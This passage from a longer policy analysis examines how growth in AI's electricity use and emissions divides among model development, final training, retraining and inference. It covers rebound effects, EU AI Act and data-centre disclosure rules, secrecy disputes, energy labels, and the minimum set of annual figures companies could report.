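| Number of training runs | None | Experiments, final runs and retraining at two dates |
| Computation per run | Estimates for leading models | Everything smaller |
| Energy per computation | Leading chips: 30–40% better each year | Older chips, actual utilisation |

Multiplying the figures in the first two rows would imply that the energy used for text chat fell by more than 90%. That may be true of simple prompts, but a fall can't explain a 50% increase.

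Spencer and Singh say that the balance of AI's energy use "has already shifted decisively from training to inference", but they give no split for before or after the shift. They also calculate that 10 billion queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use only about 3.6 TWh a year. They conclude that most planned capacity must be for other work, possibly including large-scale training, video and agents. Both claims could be true if inference for video and agents is growing very fast. The companies have not said how they will divide the capacity among these uses.

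### Published studies of AI's growth

No published study seems to have divided the growth in AI's energy use or emissions among development, final training, retraining and deployment inference. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Google and covers 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Inference used about 60% of the company's AI energy in each of those three years. When a component's share stays constant, it accounts for the same share of growth, so inference accounted for about 60% of any growth in Google's AI energy use over that period.

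Emissions growth can be broken down by country, electricity use and carbon intensity. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres, used public evidence to identify those oriented towards AI, and projected their emissions from announced expansion plans. Under current policies, projected emissions rise from 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 to 68.7 million in 2030, and the United States accounts for 35.9 million of the 48.3 million tonnes of growth. Electricity use rises from 57 to about 250 TWh. Applying LMDI to the totals shows that this increase adds 59 million tonnes, while lower average carbon intensity removes 10 million.

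Texas shows why that second number is so small. On the 2024 grid, the state's AI data centres would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030. A cleaner grid alone would reduce this to 10 million. But many of the planned sites will run their own gas generators, which Xie and colleagues project will bring the total back up to 16 million.

The inventory has no data on which jobs the servers run, so it can't be used to divide this growth between training and inference. Its boundary also differs from the IEA's. Its 57 TWh for 2024 is little more than half the 103 TWh implied by the IEA's figures for AI-focused centres, so mixing the two sources would show growth that didn't happen.

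### The delay between training and use

Even a perfect record of each year's electricity can give a misleading picture of what a model needs over its life. Suppose every generation of models uses 1 unit of energy in training and 3 units in the following year, when people use it. Training makes up 25% of each generation's lifetime energy. Now let each generation be twice the size of the last, until growth stops in year 4:

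| Year | Training new models | Using last year's models | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 25% |

Training's share of a year's energy depends on how fast training grows, because the models in use are from a smaller generation than the models in training. If training energy grows by a factor g each year and using a model takes r times as much energy as training it, training's share is g ÷ (g + r). With r = 3, that share is 40% if training energy doubles every year and 50% if it triples.

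In year 4 the total rises from 20 to 32 units, and all of the increase comes from inference. That extra inference is due to use of the large models trained the year before, so an analyst who looked only at year 4 would wrongly conclude that training had nothing to do with the increase.

The effect is smaller when the delay is shorter. If the average gap between training and use were six months, training's share under annual doubling would be 32%. The share would rise to 53% if the same 3 units were spread evenly over a three-year service life. Real gaps vary, and companies now release models within months of training them, so the 40% is an upper-end illustration for a one-year life. To correct for the delay, a developer would have to record energy by model as well as by year.

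### From arithmetic to cause

A decomposition treats the number of requests, the energy per request and the amount of training as if they changed independently, but they affect one another.

**Revenue from customers helps fund the next model**, so growth in inference can cause growth in training. The IEA reports a fivefold rise in revenue, which fits this. But companies were also building before the revenue arrived. Z.ai's research computing cost nearly seven times what it earned in the first half of 2025. Spencer and Singh report that normally cash-rich AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt that year, and that capital spending in 2026 would absorb almost all the cash the largest ones generate. Because lenders and shareholders are funding this spending in expectation of future use, a fall in actual use might leave training unchanged for a while, or cut it abruptly if it frightened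 investors.

**Better models attract users.** Ostrovsky argues that larger models are more capable and so increase demand, and notes that ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026. The two trends coincide, but over the same years people also heard about chatbots from friends, got them free on their phones and found them built into software they already had, so we can't tell from the rise in users how much was due to better models. The surge after OpenAI released its image generator in March 2025 is stronger evidence, because it followed a specific new capability within days. That surge also moved chips from research to inference.

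As that episode suggests, any causal account is more complicated when chips are scarce, because training and inference compete for the same machines. Spencer and Singh cite analysts' estimates that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. If users made half as many requests during such a shortage, a laboratory with a backlog of experiments would probably run them on the freed machines. The electricity attributed to inference would fall, but the total would hardly change. Once chips are plentiful, the same drop in requests could lead companies to buy fewer chips.

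**Reasoning moves work from training to inference.** A developer can improve answers by training a bigger model or by letting a smaller one generate more tokens before it replies. If a large model takes 100 units of energy to train and 1 per batch of requests, and a small one of equal quality takes 20 to train and 3 per batch, the small one uses less energy overall until it has served 40 batches, and more after that. In benchmark figures that Spencer and Singh reproduce, turning on reasoning raised one 70-billion-parameter model's chip energy from 0.05 to 7.6 Wh per query, though the benchmark handles one request at a time and overstates what a busy service would use.

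It is doubtful that reasoning has reduced training. Training power kept doubling after reasoning models appeared, and teaching a model to reason takes additional training, much of it spent generating practice answers, as the Olmo 3 measurements showed. Reasoning seems to have increased both training and inference. Training might have grown even faster without it, but nobody has tested that.

When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people use it more. Economists call this the rebound effect. If energy per request halves and people make 50% more requests, total energy falls by 25% instead of 50%, so the rebound cancels half of the expected saving. If requests more than double, total energy rises. William Stanley Jevons described this last outcome in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal, and it is now called the Jevons paradox.

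Spencer and Singh say that efficiency gains are fuelling wider adoption of AI in this way. Their evidence is that energy per task has dropped by at least a factor of ten a year while total consumption has grown. That pattern would also appear if people were adopting AI for other reasons and efficiency merely slowed the growth in electricity use. The earlier example, in which requests quadrupled and inference went from 60 to 140 TWh, is consistent with both:

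| Requests if efficiency had not improved | Inference energy without the improvement | Effect of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrupled anyway | 240 TWh | saved 100 TWh |
| Tripled | 180 TWh | saved 40 TWh |
| Doubled | 120 TWh | added 20 TWh |

LMDI gives −51 TWh for efficiency in all three cases, because it uses only what happened and not what would have happened otherwise.

The rebound probably differs between uses. People on free plans pay nothing per request, so efficiency can affect them only through looser limits, faster answers or new features. Businesses that pay by the token see lower prices, and an agent that was too expensive to run all day may become worth running. The rebound also depends on the kind of efficiency. If a GPU-hour costs $2 and uses 1.36 kWh of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity is about 5% of the cost. A chip that drew half the power at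 the same speed would lower the cost by less than 3%, which is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour. Software that answered twice as many requests per chip would halve the cost per request.

The IEA's scenarios leave out the rebound by design. The High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for AI and other digital services as the central projection, but data centres use 868 TWh in 2030 instead of 945 TWh. If the better efficiency raised demand by 9%, the saving of 77 TWh would disappear.

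Identifying these effects would take evidence in which one factor changed and the others did not. To measure the effect of price, a provider could lower the price of an unchanged model for a random group of business customers and compare their use with everyone else's. To measure the effect of quality, it could release a new model to some customers a few weeks before others at the same price. Companies already have the systems for such tests and may well have run them, but they have not published results in terms of energy.

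The link from use to training is harder to test, because nobody can assign revenue to laboratories at random. A researcher could look for events that changed a company's income for reasons unrelated to its models, such as a cloud partner's outage or a court ruling on fees, and check whether the company's research computing changed in the following quarters. A sudden chip shortage would also show which activity a company cuts first. With only a few large laboratories and a few years of data, even good evidence would leave wide margins of error.

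## Why the split matters for policy, and what companies must disclose

Some policies work without knowledge of the split. A carbon price applies to every tonne of emissions, whatever the servers were computing. The Netherlands stopped permitting new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, for nine months while it studied their effect on the grid (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, Brookings Institution briefing, 2026). The split matters once a government treats building models differently from running them, through limits, labels or reporting duties.

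### Counting only training

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Google researchers Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) give an example in which more training lowers AI's total energy use. They suppose that training takes 10% of the energy and serving users takes 90%, and that a new model needs twice as much energy to train but 20% less to serve.

| | Old model | New model |
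|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 20 |
| Inference | 90 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 92 |

Total energy falls by 8%, but a regulator who measured only training would see energy use double. A cap on training energy could prevent the company from building the model that saves energy.

The result depends heavily on the starting split. Doubling training lowers the total only if:

0.2 × inference's share > training's share

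Doubling training energy to save 20% on inference lowers total energy use if training accounts for less than a sixth of it. Patterson and colleagues introduce their 10:90 split between training and inference just after quoting 2019 statements from Nvidia and Amazon, which are weak evidence about today's laboratories. OpenAI's 2025 computing was about half research and development and half inference. If energy followed computing and all research and development doubled, a 20% saving on inference would leave the total 40% higher. If final training runs were a tenth of research and development and only they doubled, the total would fall by 5%. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the more efficient model also took more experiments to develop.

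Experiments can also save energy in later training. Google's automated search for a better model design caused 3.2 tonnes of emissions, after counting the company's clean power. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the resulting design saved 48 tonnes in training a single chatbot, Meena. A rule that penalised development would have discouraged the search.

A limit on each company's total energy use would avoid some of these problems, but not when one company trains a model and others run it. In the example, the developer's energy use would rise from 10 units to 20, while the 18 units saved would appear in other companies' accounts.

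### Rules on training and rules on use

Regulators could set conditions on large training runs before they begin, because only a few companies train very large models, and they plan each big run well in advance and carry it out at a few known sites. However, such a rule might not cover much of AI's energy use. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest laboratories had 38% to 51% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. If half of their computing went to building models, and a tenth of that half to final runs, a rule on final runs would cover 2% to 3% of the world's AI computing. Extending the rule to all model development would raise its coverage to between 19% and 26%.

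The wider rule would be harder to enforce. A company could call a large run an experiment, or keep training a model it had already released and report the work as an update. It could also train a smaller model and let it reason for longer, which would move energy use out of the regulated category without necessarily reducing it.

Supporters of rules on inference argue that it grows with the number of users, and that customers can act on information about it. Someone choosing between two models can't undo their training but can pick the one that uses less electricity per answer. Such rules would also cover companies that serve models they didn't train.

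The weak point of energy ratings and limits for AI models is the functional unit, the unit of work for which energy is measured. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, publishes star ratings that compare the GPU energy models use for 1,000 queries. But a model that uses less energy per token can use more per completed task, and a test that runs one request at a time can give results far from those of a busy service. A limit per answer also doesn't cap the number of answers, so total energy could still rise.

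*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) proposes standardised assessments of a model's whole life cycle before a developer may release it, including a test that weighs social benefits against environmental harms. These assessments would count training and use together, but before release nobody knows how many requests the model will answer, and its impact per use can vary tenfold or more with that number.

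Disputed estimates of the split have already reached policymakers. Tanner and colleagues' November 2025 briefing for an international dialogue on AI policy repeats the estimate that inference takes 80–90% of AI's computing power. An official who accepted that range would have good reason to concentrate on the use of models. But the large laboratories' accounts show that building models takes around half of their computing, which is a reason to give development more attention.

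### Moving work to cleaner places and hours

Training doesn't have to happen near users, so developers can place it where electricity is clean. Patterson and colleagues found that emissions per kilowatt-hour varied by a factor of about five to ten between sites, even within one country and one company. The grid supplying Google's data centre in Iowa emitted 0.478 kg per kilowatt-hour, but the figure fell to 0.080 kg after the company subtracted the wind power it had bought for the same hours.

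Moving work to cleaner hours is less attractive. Tanner and colleagues report that large operators often schedule training for times when renewable power is plentiful, but leaving expensive chips idle is a reason not to. In the earlier examples, a rented GPU cost $2 an hour and used 1.36 kWh in that time, including overheads. Pausing it for an hour saves about 11 cents of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and wastes $2 of chip time. On a grid emitting 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, avoiding one tonne of emissions by pausing would cost about $3,700, even if the job later resumed on zero-emission power. Shifting a job costs little if the chips would have been idle anyway, but a laboratory with a queue of experiments has few idle chips.

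Training and inference also overlap in how flexible they are. Batch inference, such as summarising a million documents by Friday, can be rescheduled as easily as training. Some interactive requests can be moved too. In a field trial at an Oracle data centre, software slowed or paused less urgent jobs when the grid was under stress and sent users' queries to data centres in other regions. Tanner and colleagues report that this cut the site's power by 25% for three hours while maintaining the quality of service. Online training of recommendation models, however, is hard to postpone because it has to keep up with a constant flow of new data.

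A policy meant to encourage flexible electricity use should be based on how long each job can wait and where else it could run. Whether a job is training or inference is only a rough guide to either.

### What grid planners need to know

Data centres can account for nearly 80% of electricity demand in Dublin and 42% in Frankfurt, so planners there need to know how the sites' power use will vary. In a training run, thousands of chips work in step. They can draw nearly constant power for weeks, but their power use can drop sharply within seconds if the job fails or stops to save its progress. Power use for chat services rises and falls with users' daily activity. Knowing whether a site will train models or run chat services should help planners predict its pattern of demand.

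But a data centre's purpose can change before it is connected to the grid. The average wait for a large new connection in established European and North American hubs is seven to ten years, according to Tanner and colleagues, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. By some estimates, data-centre companies also request five to ten times the capacity they will eventually build, to secure a place in the queue. If a company stated in its application that a site was "for training", that information would be almost no use by the time the site opened. Use can also change within a day, as DeepSeek switches servers between inference and training from day to night.

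It is more useful for regulators to set terms for the load itself, such as its maximum power, how quickly that power may change and how much the operator must cut at short notice. Ireland's regulator does roughly this through its connection policy, which covers on-site generation and the ability to reduce demand when the national system is under stress. Tanner and colleagues cite a Duke University study which found that the US grid could take about 100 gigawatts of additional data centres without new power plants if the centres limited their use in the few hours of highest demand each year. Regulators don't need to know the split for either measure, but forecasters still need it to predict where and how fast demand will grow.

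### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation. The required contents, listed in Annex XI as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the computing used for training, the training time and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing used.

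That wording doesn't set a system boundary. "Energy consumption of the model" could mean the final training run, all the development work behind it, or public use of the model. Companies may base the energy figure on the computing used, which suggests training, since that is the only computing the same list mentions. But the energy requirement doesn't mention experiments, failed runs or retraining, so two companies could report very different amounts and both claim to comply.

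The Act's voluntary code of practice is more specific. In its transparency chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), signatories commit to keep their documentation up to date and to give relevant information to companies that build products on the model. Tanner and colleagues report that the code calls for the energy used in training and a benchmarked amount of computation for inference. The benchmark shows how many calculations a test task takes, so estimating a year's inference energy would also require the hardware's efficiency and the volume of use. Retraining might appear as a revised training figure, but not as a separate one.

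The documentation is for authorities and business customers, and providers don't have to publish it. The Act also exempts most openly licensed models, although developers of open models such as Olmo 3 have published some of the best measurements.

More detailed requirements may follow. Article 40 of the Act, quoted by the French regulator Arcep (2025), calls for standards on the energy that high-risk AI systems use over their life cycle and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a Commission study of how to measure the energy used in development, training and inference. The study could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI, but MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the Act.

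Under a separate EU rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report each year to a European database. They supply the site's total energy use and the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Officials can use these figures to calculate PUE, but not how much energy went to AI, let alone to training. The public sees only national and EU totals.

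A new EU label will make some information about individual data centres public. The Commission put forward the rules on 21 September 2026, and Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). In a March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the main ratings run from A to G for PUE and for water use per kilowatt-hour of computing, and a PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A.

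PUE is a poor guide to how much energy a site uses. Suppose its servers use 100 units and everything else uses 15, giving a PUE of 1.15 and an A rating. If the operator halves the servers' energy and the overhead falls only to 10, the total drops from 115 to 60, but the PUE rises to 1.2 and the rating falls to B. The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the draft regulation for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment.

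Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) reports that a revised draft from July requires operators to measure computing energy at each rack of servers. Those readings, combined with logs of which jobs ran on which racks, would be enough to divide a site's energy by purpose, but operators would report only the site's total. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. A review by the end of 2028 will consider indicators for computing equipment and some auditing.

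| Measure | Development | Final training | Retraining | Inference | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | Unclear | Energy, or an estimate from computing | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Code of practice (voluntary) | Not separate | Energy | Not separate | Computation for a test task | No |
| EU data-centre reporting | Within site total | Within site total | Within site total | Within site total | National and EU totals |
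| Planned EU data-centre label | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Ratings for each site |

The United States requires much less disclosure. In their briefing for the November 2025 dialogue, Tanner and colleagues found that technology companies had few if any duties to disclose training energy, data-centre water use or AI's carbon footprint in a consistent and verifiable way. California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, requires large companies that do business in the state to report emissions by scope, so training and inference in a company's own data centres fall into the same total. Federal estimates of data-centre electricity use, such as the 176 TWh that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated for 2023, don't show any company's split between training and inference either.

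### Standards for comparable figures

Existing standards are strongest at the building level. The ISO/IEC 30134 series defines PUE and similar measures for water and carbon, but doesn't separate AI from other computing. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) describes a newer ISO document, TR 20226, which covers computing load, resource use and carbon over an AI system's whole life. As a technical report, TR 20226 offers guidance but sets no requirements.

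The Green Software Foundation, an industry body, takes software as its starting point. Its Software Carbon Intensity specification uses this formula:

score = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ number of functional units

The specification's version for AI scores providing a model separately from using it, which is a step towards the split. But each score is a rate, such as grams per token or grams per conversation. Readers can't compare companies that use different units, and they can't calculate a company's total without the number of tokens or conversations.

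The most relevant standard may be P7100, which the engineering association IEEE is still writing. Tanner and colleagues say it will cover both training and inference, and distinguish AI from general-purpose computing. It will need to define where each begins and ends. Kim and colleagues cite the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, as saying that these boundaries remain unclear. Unless the standard settled them, companies' figures would not be comparable, even if it required accurate meters.

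The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is also adding rules for data centres. One proposal would keep both location-based and market-based figures, which would make emissions easier to compare but wouldn't separate training, retraining and inference.

### Secrecy, cost and misleading numbers

Companies object that energy figures reveal commercial secrets, and figures for individual models can do so. Each H100 accounted for about 1.36 kWh an hour in Olmo 3's pretraining. Dividing the run's 1,423 MWh by that number gives 1.05 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the true figure. A competitor could estimate the GPU-hours behind a secret model the same way if it knew which chips were used. Inference energy combined with token counts would also reveal a good deal about the cost of serving customers.

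Annual totals published months later reveal much less. Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose something close to the split in money terms when they listed on the stock exchange, so it is hard to argue that the split in kilowatt-hours must always stay secret.

The EU's data-centre rules make all information about individual sites confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that the clause copies, almost word for word, identical proposals made by Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope in early 2024. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, including the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. One of the ten, Kristina Irion, argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre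 environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament have since asked the Commission to drop the clause.

The Commission maintains that confidentiality was always part of its proposal. Sources told Schmidt and Joyner that officials fear operators would stop reporting if the public could see each site's data. Even with confidentiality, only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770 sites, have reported, and the Commission considers 80% of the data reliable.

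The gaps affect later regulation. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) opposes minimum performance standards because too little baseline data exists. The association has a point about the data. The secrecy clause prevents researchers from checking whether the baseline is as poor as the industry says, though it is not the direct cause of the problem, since officials can see each site's figures. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the date for the proposal on those standards, so better reporting would have to come soon to influence it.

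Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, because their cluster software already logs jobs and labelling only the largest jobs would cover most of the computing. A start-up that rents a few servers has less to gain from labelling, and a threshold like the 500 kW in the EU's data-centre rules could exempt it.

Misleading numbers are a more serious problem. DeepSeek reported that training its reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000 on 512 chips, and many news stories presented this as the price of a leading model. The figure could be accurate, but it covered only the last stage, reinforcement learning, as Tanner and colleagues explain. Training the base model had taken about 2,048 chips for two months. At $2 per GPU-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what 2,048 chips could supply in two months.

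This is a reason for companies to disclose more, with a stated boundary, and for outsiders to check the figures. Schön and colleagues want independent verification and public, standardised figures to replace companies' own reports. Verification matters especially for the split, because a company that wanted to look efficient could move computing jobs between categories without changing its total.

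### How people respond to an energy label

Labels depend on people using the information. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, tested whether they do with 365 people in the United Kingdom. Participants chose between two fictional chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. One group saw only the stars, while the other also saw an EU-style energy rating, F for the five-star chatbot and B for the three-star one.

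With the energy rating, 39.3% of people chose the three-star model, compared with 4.7% without it. The effect was stronger among people who cared more about the environment.

Both chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, yet people who had picked the "efficient" one reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33, against 6.00) and lower quality (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people rate answers lower because they expect them to be worse. That is plausible, but participants chose their own chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Random assignment would have been a better test.

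The experiment found no sign that choosing the efficient model led people to use it more. Both groups wrote four or five prompts and similar amounts of text. But the study had very little statistical power to detect such a difference, so it doesn't rule one out.

If the efficient model used a quarter of the energy per answer, the change in choices would lower average inference energy by 27%. At a company where inference accounts for half of total energy use, that would lower the total by about 13%, assuming development and training stayed the same. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because participants made a single choice with the ratings in front of them and no important work at stake, whereas many people never change their chatbot's default model.

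A label for inference also leaves out the energy used to build the model. A small model distilled from a large one could earn a B for its answers while the energy used to train the large model appeared on no label. Customers could still use the label to judge the effect of one more question, but not to work out which company's models used less energy in total, including training.

### The smallest useful set of figures

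An outsider needs at least four numbers a year to calculate how much each of the four components contributes to growth. Three percentages are enough to divide a total, since the fourth follows by subtraction, but calculating growth also requires the total itself. The simplest four numbers for companies to disclose are the energy used by each component, including cooling and other overheads. They should report the energy used by idle machines as a fifth figure, because analysts disagree about how to classify it.

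| Annual figure | Who holds the information |
|---|---|
| Development energy | The developer knows each job's purpose; the site's operator can measure its power |
| Final-training energy | The developer and site operator; under the AI Act, providers must already document an energy figure |
| Retraining energy | The developer, or a customer that fine-tunes the model itself |
| Deployment-inference energy | The company that runs the service, using the operator's power readings |
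| Idle energy | The site's operator, and the company that reserved the machines |

When a developer rents its chips, no single company has all the data needed to split energy use by purpose. Anthropic, for example, knows which of its jobs are experiments, while Amazon and Google can measure the electricity those jobs use in their buildings. A reporting rule would have to require cloud companies to share the power readings with their customers. It should also make whoever decides what a machine runs responsible for reporting its energy use, so that a cloud company and its customer don't both count it.

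Suppose a company reports these figures, in gigawatt-hours:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Final training | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Retraining | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Deployment inference | 55 | 90 | +35 |
| Idle machines | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 170 | +50 |

An outsider can see that inference accounted for 70% of the growth. Inference's share of the first year's total is 50% if the outsider spreads idle energy over all four components, and 54% if they assign it all to inference. To calculate emissions, they would need the same five figures for each region where the company computes. They could then multiply each region's figures by its grid's published carbon intensity to get location-based emissions without relying on the company's own carbon accounting.

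In the EU, officials could check such reports against data they already receive. The five figures for a site, added up across every company using it, should equal the total energy its operator reports to the European database. A mismatch would mean that some electricity was left out or counted twice. An auditor would still have to inspect the job logs to find out whether a company had labelled an experiment as inference.
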